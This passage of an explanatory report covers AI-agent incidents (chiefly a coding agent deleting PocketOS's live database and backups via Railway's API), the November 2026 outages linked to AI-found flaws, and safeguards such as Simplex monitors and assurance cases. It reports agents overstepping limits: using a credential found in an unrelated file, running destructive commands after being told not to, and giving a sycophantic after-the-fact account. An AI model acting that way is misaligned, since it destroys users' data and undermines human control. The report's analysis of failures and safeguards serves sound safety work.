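The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system did so immediately. This deleted the live database stored on the volume, along with its backups.

The next morning, a Saturday, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. By April 27 Railway had recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane confirmed the recovery. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

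### Why no check stopped the request

Crane says the agent had explicit safety rules, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But as the agent quoted it, that rule covered only "git commands", which manage versions of source code, not cloud storage. A broader rule might also have failed, because a written rule is part of the text the model processes, and nothing forces the model's output to comply with it. Crane cites an earlier case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

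Cursor also advertises guardrails that can block commands harmful to live systems, and recommends human approval for sensitive operations. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval, so it is unclear whether those guardrails failed or were switched off.

Railway did not ask for confirmation either. Abdelwahab gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers' automated scripts rely on Railway's programming interface (API) to carry out any request with a valid token. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay.

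Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed and PocketOS had the broadest kind, though he admits that Railway's design made the broad one easiest to choose. Both may be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens he describes limit which projects or environments a program can access, but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's addresses needs access to the live environment, so even a narrower one might have been able to delete the live volume.

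They also describe the backups differently. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps copies off-site in case a data centre fails. He does not specify which copy his colleagues restored. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so the backups were little help to people waiting for a car.

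### A wrong action and a wrong answer

The agent's request to delete the volume took effect before anyone at PocketOS read it, so the company could only try to reverse the damage. If a chatbot had recommended the deletion instead, someone could have checked what the volume contained first.

Delaying a deletion gives people time to catch a mistake. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so if the dashboard's 48-hour delay had applied, he could have cancelled the deletion and lost nothing. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. This works for stored data because the host can keep it for two more days, but it does not help once an email has been sent or a robot arm has moved.

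A person has to approve those actions beforehand, which works only if the requests are rare. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous request arrives about every 50 days. By then the user is probably approving everything without reading it. It is better for the agent to ask only before actions that nobody can undo.

Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would be a weak check, because an agent that can find a volume's identifier can probably also find and type its name. Approval on a separate device is stronger, provided the agent cannot read the user's messages.

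### The model's error and the size of the loss

The model erred by deleting a volume without checking what it held, using a credential that nobody had given it for the task. The reason is less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given".

This text is weak evidence of what caused the error, although Crane treats it as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. A user who has just lost his data and demands an explanation is likely to get an apology, whatever the cause. The request that deleted the data is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway both reproduce it.

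Conventional faults turned this error into a serious loss. The table shows what the same agent would probably have done to PocketOS if one of those faults had been absent.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The token could only manage web addresses | Railway refuses the request |
| The agent could reach only tokens for the test system | PocketOS loses test data at most |
| API deletions had a 48-hour delay | PocketOS cancels the deletion that afternoon |
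| PocketOS kept recent backups under a separate login | PocketOS restores most of its data itself |

None of these changes requires better AI, and each would also have protected PocketOS from a faulty script or a thief who found the token. So PocketOS and Railway bear much of the responsibility for the size of the loss. Still, the token caused no reported harm until an agent went looking for a credential. A forgotten password in an unrelated file is more dangerous when a program can search every file in seconds and try any password it finds.

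Railway now encourages customers to connect their agents through a dedicated service that offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens not stored on the user's machine. An agent that can also run ordinary commands could still pick up an old token and bypass the service, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

### The lost television season

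The evidence for the Swedish case is much weaker. On October 14, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent onto a server, where it deleted the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Örn (2026) reported in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* that many hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it did not know of any AI involvement. It postponed the premiere from November 22 to 2027.

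Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that a backup had failed but the raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season.

Some coverage still repeats the original claim despite the denial. Tom's Hardware blames an agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, although the article includes TV4's conclusion. Prada (2026) also blames an agent in the text of *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, below a subheading that gives TV4's explanation.

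In the PocketOS case, the customer and the hosting company agree that an agent sent the request but dispute who was at fault. In the Swedish case, the claim rests on anonymous sources, and a named executive contradicted it after an investigation. TV4 does not appear to have published its findings and may want to protect its own reputation or Mastiff's, but the case should not count as an AI failure unless better evidence emerges. Whatever caused the deletion, the broadcaster lost a finished season because the backup failed.

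### An interruption at Amazon

"Human error" can also mean that an employee gave an agent too much access. Amazon blamed "user error" for an interruption at its cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that customers could not use one system for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Four unnamed people said the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

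Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause trouble with any developer tool, "AI-powered or not". It also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident entirely false. Both explanations of the December interruption could be true, because excessive access would explain how an agent was able to delete an environment but not why it did so. Amazon has since required a second person's review for access to live systems.

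The interruption affected Cost Explorer, a non-essential service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon called the interruption "brief" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, although it lasted 13 hours.

No operator of an essential service, such as a hospital or a power grid, appears to have publicly attributed an interruption in 2025 or 2026 to an agent's mistake. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) links some of the November 2026 outages instead to companies hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found.

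### Whether people make fewer mistakes

People also delete live data. If TV4 is right, a person erased the television season. Cloudflare's engineers caused the February 2026 outage with an automatic task that began removing every customer's address block.

Futurism describes a similar case from the summer of 2025, in which a startup's owner said that the coding agent Replit had wiped a key database. No published study appears to compare how often agents and people make such mistakes. Counting news reports would probably exaggerate the agents' share, because an agent's mistake is more likely to make the news than an engineer's.

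In *Poll*, Sutter asked developers whether they had seen AI agents do harm, after hearing repeated reports of problems that included deleted live data. Even thousands of "yes" answers would not show how often agents do harm without the number of tasks they had performed. The TruDi injury reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. Developers who have seen a disaster may also be more likely to answer.

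The comparison also depends on whether one counts mistakes per command or per year. Suppose a company's engineers run 50 commands a week that could delete live data, and get one in 10,000 wrong. They will cause an accident about once every four years. An agent that runs 1,000 such commands a week and gets one in 20,000 wrong will cause two or three a year. The agent's error rate is half the engineers', but it causes ten times as many accidents because it does 20 times as much work.

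Abdelwahab argues that people at least know why they are running a command and what "production" means, while an agent works from its own interpretation of the task, which can drift. He offers no data, and tired engineers also confuse test and live systems. But an engineer who lacked a password for a test system would usually ask a colleague before trying one from an unrelated file. This is a good reason to give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer it works for. PocketOS's agent, however, could use a token with access to everything in the company's Railway account, because someone had left the token on the same machine.

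## The November 2026 outages and the rush to patch flaws found by AI

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, computer failures in the United States halted flights, cut people off from their email and bank accounts, and disrupted a classified intelligence network. Officials found no sign of an attack, and the halt to flights began with a newly installed router. Many people blamed AI, suspecting that hackers had used it or that it had written bad code. AI probably did contribute indirectly to the trouble at some banks, whose staff were hurrying to install patches (software repairs) for flaws that AI models had found.

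### Six days of failures

The table lists the cause each organisation stated. For the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, it lists the cause FAA officials later gave Congress. NSA stands for National Security Agency.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | Email and other Microsoft 365 services, for nearly a day | A dormant software defect that appeared under heavy load |
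| November 13 | FAA | Departures nationwide, for more than four hours | A badly installed router that flooded an old network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' access to banking, and transactions with other banks | An internal software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Several applications for pilots, for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| November 17 | NSA | An internal network for classified information | Routine maintenance |

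Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week, and Apple blamed a faulty internal update for an interruption to iCloud and other services.

The outages varied widely in scale. According to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026), the FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. United's failure affected fewer than 150 flights. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that 450 million people lost access to their Microsoft inboxes, but that figure is presumably the service's total number of users, not the number who noticed the outage.

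Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had looked closely at the earlier outages and ruled out cyberattacks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the failures were connected.

### The ground stop and the AI system blamed for it

The suspicion about the FAA arose because on November 10, three days before the ground stop, the agency had extended SMART, an $875 million AI system, to the airspace of all 22 regional control centres. House Democrats had asked for an audit of the system in October because they feared it might interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information.

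But SMART does a different job from the equipment that failed. On November 13, controllers had trouble with their radar and radio signals, which reach them over a telecommunications network. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) explains that a team near Washington uses SMART to analyse flight schedules, weather and other data. The team sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers. A bad recommendation could delay a flight or send it on a poor route.

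L3Harris, the contractor that maintains this network, was replacing its copper wires with optical fibre. The work requires new routers, made by Juniper, that translate between the old and new parts of the network. Soon after a technician switched one on in El Dorado, Arkansas, it began sending about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. That is a low rate, but it was enough to destabilise the FAA's ageing equipment.

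Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). This was a common-mode failure, since one flood of messages disrupted both the primary lines and their backups.

The best evidence for the router explanation is that the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a site in Amarillo, Texas, where another new router had malfunctioned.

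The parties still disagree about who was at fault. On November 30, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and asked the manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, had said the device worked as the installer had configured it. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House panel on December 1 that the cause was a bad installation on a flawed fibre line, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

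These accounts may all be partly right. Officials say the same devices had been installed in the network at least 68 times without trouble, so an incompatibility alone cannot explain the failure. Something at El Dorado must have been different, such as the settings or the fibre line. But the trouble in Amarillo makes it less likely that one technician's mistake explains everything.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on December 2 that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and failed to monitor the network adequately. He also admitted that the FAA's oversight had been too weak. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris said it would cooperate.

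None of them blames AI. The work at El Dorado was a planned replacement of old wiring rather than a hurried security patch, so the indirect explanation does not fit either. The timing of SMART's launch is weak evidence, because nearly every large organisation in 2026 has recently introduced some AI system.

### Microsoft's dormant defect

Microsoft's failure began with a defect introduced in a July update to its gateway servers, which direct traffic to its email service. The defect did no noticeable harm for about four months. Microsoft (2026) explained in its November 20 report that the failure came when maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from its Teams service had moved to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. The servers would have handled this load without the defect.

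An invented example shows why all three conditions mattered. Suppose 100 servers carry 70 units of traffic each, and the defect freezes any server that carries more than 100 units. Maintenance removes 14 servers, Teams adds 15 per cent to the traffic, and peak demand adds another 10 per cent. Each remaining server then carries about 103 units. If any one condition had been absent, each server would have carried fewer than 94 units.

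Once the first servers freeze, the system moves their traffic to the others. If ten freeze, the other 76 have to carry about 117 units each, so they freeze too. Engineers call this a *cascading failure*. At Microsoft, more than 80 per cent of the affected gateway servers stopped responding, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Microsoft's capacity had been reduced by 14 per cent, as in the example.

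There appears to be no public evidence that AI wrote the July update or found a flaw that the update fixed. A few more days of ordinary testing would probably not have caught the defect, since it went undetected through months of real use. Finding it would have required a test that combined reduced capacity with unusually heavy traffic.

### Patches at the banks and the NSA

The evidence for an indirect link to AI is stronger for the bank outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that badly applied patches were linked to both the banking outages and the NSA outage. AI models had found the flaws that the patches were meant to fix. The *Washington Sun* also reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress this, but it relied on three anonymous sources, as McAfee notes in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world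 is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (2026). The two accounts may not be independent, because Warner's office and the newspaper's sources could have heard the same briefing.

Stronger support came on November 24, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed the recent banking glitches to rapid security patching prompted by AI, according to Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026). Moynihan is in a position to know about his own bank, but he also has a reason to prefer this explanation, since customers may forgive a bank more readily for protecting their money than for careless maintenance.

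In October, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. The patches may not have caused every fault that week, but mistakes are likely when 4,000 people are changing a bank's software.

It is less clear whether a security patch caused the outage at JPMorgan Chase. In its published explanation, the bank blamed an "internal software bug" but did not specify whether the bug came from a patch, and Warner's office spoke only of the banking outages in general.

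The NSA's public statement is also vague. The agency described "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", which could include installing patches, and said that mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that the agency gave no further details about the cause or extent of the problem. The evidence for a bad patch at the NSA comes from Warner's office and anonymous sources.

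Some headlines went much further, including that of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. According to the article, the reported trouble came from updates meant to keep out hackers equipped with AI. In that account, AI found the flaws, and people decided how quickly to install the patches. But the article lists the FAA, Microsoft and United failures before introducing the claim about patches, so a reader could easily conclude that AI caused all of them.

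### Whether the week was unusual

Downdetector, the site where people report outages, received nearly 6 million reports of problems in the United States in the seven days to November 16, its highest weekly total in a year. But it recorded only three major outages in 30 days, compared with the usual five, according to Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026).

These figures are compatible. The number of reports depends on how many people a failure affects, and Microsoft's email service and Chase both have a great many customers. The count of outages does not indicate that systems were breaking more often. If major outages occur at random and average five per month, about one month in four will have three or fewer.

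Random events also cluster more than people expect. Three outages scattered at random over 30 days will all fall within a week of each other about one time in seven. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told Walker that people tend to see patterns whether or not they exist.

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said the incidents had very little in common and "nothing to do with shipping code with AI", and that cascading failures have happened for decades. Her view fits the published explanations for the FAA and Microsoft incidents, but she spoke a week before Moynihan's statement about the banks.

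The Downdetector figures count against the claim that AI-driven patching had already made major outages more common across the country. They don't disprove his account, because a patch can cause one bank's outage in an otherwise quiet month. They also cannot show whether there have been more small interruptions, or more failures on internal networks that the public cannot see, such as the NSA's.

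### More flaws than anyone can test repairs for

Software companies and researchers publish newly found flaws in a shared catalogue, where each receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The catalogue's 2026 total passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the figure for all of 2025. In October, it gained 17,049 entries, nearly four times as many as in October 2025, according to Lichtenberg's *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (2026).

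AI is probably the main reason for the increase. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks these flaws, attributes most of it to AI-assisted searching. But the catalogue doesn't record how people found each flaw, so nobody can calculate AI's share from it.

More fixes mean more chances to break something, even if each fix is as safe as before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If one fix in 1,000 caused a serious fault for a company that installs them all, the company would average one such fault about every 17 months at 60 fixes a month, and more than one a month at 1,200.

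Patches can also interfere with one another. Ten patches make 45 pairs, while 200 make 19,900, so a company cannot test every combination. An old banking system may have further dependencies that nobody has fully documented.

Time pressure also makes each patch riskier. Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, said in the Reuters report that emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, often without the full set of tests. These patches may change the operating system or network software that everything else depends on. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect.

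### The cost of waiting

A company that tests a patch for two weeks leaves the flaw open for those two weeks. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed.

Sources disagree about how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Nicole Perlroth, a former *New York Times* cybersecurity reporter, wrote that the mean time to exploitation had fallen to minus seven days, which would mean attackers typically use a flaw before a repair exists. According to VulnCheck's less alarming figures, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

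The gap between the mean and the median is hard to explain. If half of the flaws took at least 80 days to be exploited, the other half would have to be exploited more than three months before publication, on average, for the mean to be minus seven days. The two figures probably describe different sets of flaws or count days from different starting points.

The choice between speed and testing depends on the flaw. Suppose testing reduces the chance that a patch causes an outage from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and *q* is the chance that attackers use the flaw against the company during the test. If an outage costs *B* and a break-in costs *A*, the company should test first when

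*q* × *A* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *B*.

In a hypothetical case, testing a patch lowers the chance of an outage from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and a break-in does 20 times as much harm as an outage. Testing first is then better if the chance of a break-in during the two weeks of testing is below about 1 in 2,200.

Most flaws probably fall below that threshold. VulnCheck knew of real attacks using only 1,363 of the year's 100,000 published flaws, or about 1.4 per cent. If attackers tried a tenth of those on this company, and a tenth of those attempts came during the test, the chance of an attack during the test would be about 1 in 7,000 for an average flaw. But if criminals are already using a flaw against similar companies, the chance might be 1 in 100. The expected cost of waiting would then be more than 20 times the benefit of testing.

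This suggests that companies should rush a small share of patches and test the rest. Bressers likewise argues that defenders with few resources need to know which flaws to deal with first. A separate recount of the catalogue found that the number of flaws flagged for urgent repair had not grown much, even as the total doubled. If so, companies could make considerably fewer emergency changes without leaving the most dangerous flaws open.

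This approach is risky because the 1.4 per cent is a minimum. Some attacks go unnoticed, and attackers had had little time to use flaws published in October. AI may also make it easy to attack flaws that criminals used to ignore.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who is now a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in the Reuters report that AI already helps attackers find and exploit flaws. She thinks it helps defenders more, because companies can find ten times as many flaws with it. But finding a flaw doesn't protect a company until it installs the patch. The banks were hurrying to install patches when some of their systems failed.

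Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects discoveries of flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems. He compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. Discoveries will fall only if developers add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones. AI has also sped up the writing of new software, and Walker reports that engineers are already struggling to review it all.

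## Engineering safeguards and legal requirements

No company can repair every flaw before it causes trouble, so engineers also try to keep a system safe when part of it fails. They can have a simple controller take over from a complex one, install backups that work differently from the original, and write an *assurance case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. These methods help with AI components, but none can guarantee that a model's judgement is right. EU law will require makers of high-risk AI systems to protect those systems against faults and attacks, but not before December 2027. The United States and its allies have issued guidance for industrial plants, but following it is voluntary.

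### What testing cannot establish

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that it will cause certain harms very rarely or never, such as no more than once in a million uses. Testing alone can seldom justify such a claim. A system that fails once in *n* uses on average has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3*n* tests in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an engineer therefore needs about 3 million tests without a failure. The most critical conventional systems have to fail less than once in a billion uses. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 3 billion tests, or 95 years at one test per second, and the tests would still have to resemble real use.

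For conventional systems, engineers rely on an almost complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for trained models, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. They recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can check. Other researchers try to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training and built-in limits. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in this too, but say it often fails to assess the possible harm realistically.

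### A simple controller in reserve

The *Simplex architecture* lets engineers use a component they don't trust. The machine is normally run by a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify. A monitor checks whether a simple, verified controller could still bring the machine to safety, and switches to that controller just before the machine reaches a state where it couldn't.

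Suppose a trained model drives a delivery vehicle, and the simple controller can only brake. If the vehicle travels at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a*, and needs a time *τ* before the brakes take effect, the monitor has to intervene when the nearest obstacle is

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

away. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 15 metres. However badly the model drives, the vehicle will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle, provided that the monitor, the brakes and the distance measurement all work. Engineers have to verify a line of arithmetic and some machinery instead of billions of weights.

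If the distance measurement comes from the same vision model that drives the vehicle, the monitor will miss any obstacle that the model misses. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult to build a guard for a self-driving car without using AI for perception. They propose layers of protection, in which a guard that uses some AI is itself checked by a simpler or different guard, and the last layer is conventional engineering. On the delivery vehicle, the last layer could be a laser rangefinder. It cannot distinguish a child from a lamp post, but the monitor only needs to know how far away the obstacle is.

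A cautious monitor also makes the machine less useful. On a crowded street something is nearly always within 15 metres, so the vehicle would have to slow to about 2 metres per second, at which it can stop within 1.4 metres. The design also works only if a simple safe action exists. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in the air, and the robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan showed that stopping can be dangerous when many vehicles do it at once.

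### Backups that share a weakness

Another approach is to install a second channel, a complete set of sensors and software that can do the same job. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million uses. But suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a bug in a program they share. If *p* is the chance that a channel fails and *β* is the share of its failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is

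*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]².

If *p* is 0.001 and *β* is 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a millionth. The two channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times the rate given by the simple calculation.

| Design | All channels fail together |
|---|---|
| Two channels, no shared causes | once in 1,000,000 uses |
| Two channels, a tenth of failures shared | once in 9,900 uses |
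| Three channels, a tenth of failures shared by all | once in 10,000 uses |
| Two channels, a hundredth of failures shared | once in 91,000 uses |

Adding a third channel barely helps, because a shared cause of failure disables it too. Removing most of the shared causes makes the original two channels together about nine times as reliable.

*β* is effectively 1 for a successful attack on identical software, because the same attack works on both copies. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) states that identical backups offer no protection against attackers who exploit software flaws. A backup with different hardware and separately written software might survive, but it is expensive to develop, and a small drone may lack the computing power to run both versions at once. Separately written programs can also contain the same types of flaw if their programmers used similar methods.

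### A learned substitute for hacked software

Salehi and Pattabiraman, at the University of British Columbia, designed Chameleon to provide a different backup that nobody has to write by hand. It protects the autopilots of drones and small ground vehicles against *memory corruption*, in which an attacker exploits a bug to overwrite a program's memory. For example, a message longer than the space reserved for it may overwrite the information that determines which instructions run next. Existing tools can detect such an attack, but they usually stop the program, which could make a flying drone crash.

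Chameleon divides the autopilot into 12 to 26 compartments, each responsible for a task such as updating the altitude. The researchers recorded each compartment's inputs and outputs on more than 100 missions per vehicle, then trained a small neural network to imitate it. When a detector finds an attack, the system disables the compromised compartment and uses its neural network instead. The network accepts only a fixed set of numbers and does arithmetic on them, so an overlong message that compromised the original compartment is unlikely to work on it.

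The researchers simulated an attack on five missions and flew each mission five times. They counted a mission as recovered if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination, to allow for errors in satellite positioning.

| Response to the attack | Average distance from destination | Range across missions |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon's learned substitute | 7.8 m | 5.1 to 9.6 m |
| Fixed default values | 48.2 m | 29.2 to 69.3 m |
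| No protection | 271 m | 26.9 to 380.3 m |

Chameleon recovered all five missions and the alternatives recovered none. The default values come from an earlier system called Gecko, which also allows handwritten replacements that might have done better. The researchers did not test these replacements, and they had to rebuild parts of Gecko because its public version was incomplete.

On three real vehicles, Chameleon used 8.5 per cent more processor time and about 9 per cent of the on-board memory. Switching to a substitute also reduces precision somewhat. When the researchers triggered the switch without an attack, the simulated vehicles ended an average of 5.4 metres from their destinations, and 8.9 metres at worst. A false alarm is therefore tolerable for a drone that lands in a field, but perhaps not for one that lands on a small rooftop. A missed attack is worse, because the attacker keeps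 control.

Chameleon reverses the usual Simplex arrangement by using a trained model as the fallback for ordinary software. Its networks differ from the code they replace, but nobody has verified them as engineers would verify a simple controller. On the hardest test mission, which included a sudden change from steady cruising to sharp manoeuvres, one network's average speed error rose from 0.2 to almost 0.6 metres per second. The researchers excluded evasion attacks, false sensor signals and hardware faults from their tests. They argue that handwritten substitutes take a lot of work and can be unsafe if oversimplified. That is a good reason to use a learned substitute where no verified one exists, but not to replace a verified one.

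### Proofs about the code around a model

Removing memory errors before anyone can exploit them would be better still. A *formal proof* can establish mathematically that a program never does certain things. Such proofs used to take experts years, but in October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that many programs share). In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

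The project began with existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since an input of just 100 bytes can take more than 10^240 values, but a proof can cover all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 test programs built from the libraries. The proofs show that each program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs and a separate proof-checking program, Rocq, verified them, so a mistake in Claude's reasoning would lead to a rejected proof rather than a false guarantee.

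This matters for AI systems because most of their code is ordinary software. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that an attacker with access to a system will often find it more practical to attack the software around a model than to calculate a deceptive input. That software can also fail by accident. Cloudflare's new proxy crashed because its code did not handle an oversized file, and an attempt to prove that the code could never crash would have exposed the mistake.

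The guarantee holds only for the computer that the proof describes, in this case a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded program under a simplified version of Linux. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to describe mathematically, but proofs may soon cover them too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what two security companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running under Linux. A proof about software also normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there, but a Rowhammer attack can change the stored data.

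Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that a proof establishes only the property someone chose to state. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point is sound. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right property becomes the main difficulty. "Never crashes" is easy to state, yet many harmful errors involve no crash. Cloudflare's old proxy kept running while it gave every visitor a score of zero, and Railway's system deleted PocketOS's data as the request specified.

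*Logic bugs* are errors that break a program's unwritten rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

A proof that software won't crash also does little against malicious files, because the software can run an attacker's code without crashing. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to Smith and Ingram. The attackers exploited a file format that can run hidden code as the model loads. Smith and Ingram recommend checking digital signatures and testing unfamiliar models on an isolated machine first.

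None of these proofs covers whether the model's outputs are correct. Engineers might prove that the software that opens a camera image never crashes. But to prove that a model always recognises a stop sign, they would need an exact definition, in pixels, of every image that contains one, and nobody has such a definition.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines proofs, tests and other evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For the delivery vehicle, the main claim might be that it will hit a stationary person less than once in a million trips. The supporting claims and evidence could be as follows:

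- The rangefinder detects a person at 15 metres, as tests in rain, fog and darkness show.
- The monitor always intervenes in time, as a formal proof shows.
- The brakes are strong enough, as measurements on wet roads with worn tyres show.
- The driving model cannot switch off the monitor, as a review of the wiring and software shows.

None of these claims depends on how well the model drives, so the company can update the model without redoing the whole argument, as long as the new version still cannot interfere with the monitor. A reviewer can challenge each step separately, for example by asking whether the rangefinder and the monitor share a power supply with the model's computer.

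An assurance case covers only the dangers its writers considered. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many serious failures result from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified, and that engineers often define the system too narrowly. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the CrowdStrike outage. Similarly, a sound assurance case for a single robotaxi could have omitted the queue for remote assistance. A company also has an incentive to find its own argument convincing, so an independent reviewer should examine it.

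### What Article 15 requires

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including hiring and the safety of electricity and water supplies. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, though the Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval rules.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and how the maker measured this. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults that arise inside it or in its surroundings. If it continues to learn after sale, the maker must limit the risk that biased outputs distort what it learns next.

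The system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoning, evasion attacks, theft of confidential information and flaws in the model. The article does not name prompt injection, but the general duty to resist outside manipulation seems broad enough to include it.

The article does not set a maximum failure rate or define "appropriate". Makers may achieve robustness through backups or fail-safe plans, but the backups need not differ from the original. A company could install two identical channels and argue that it had followed the text, even though a single attack could disable both. The Commission must encourage the development of better measurement methods, which could make the duty more precise. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025)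 also identify legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say earlier research had largely neglected.

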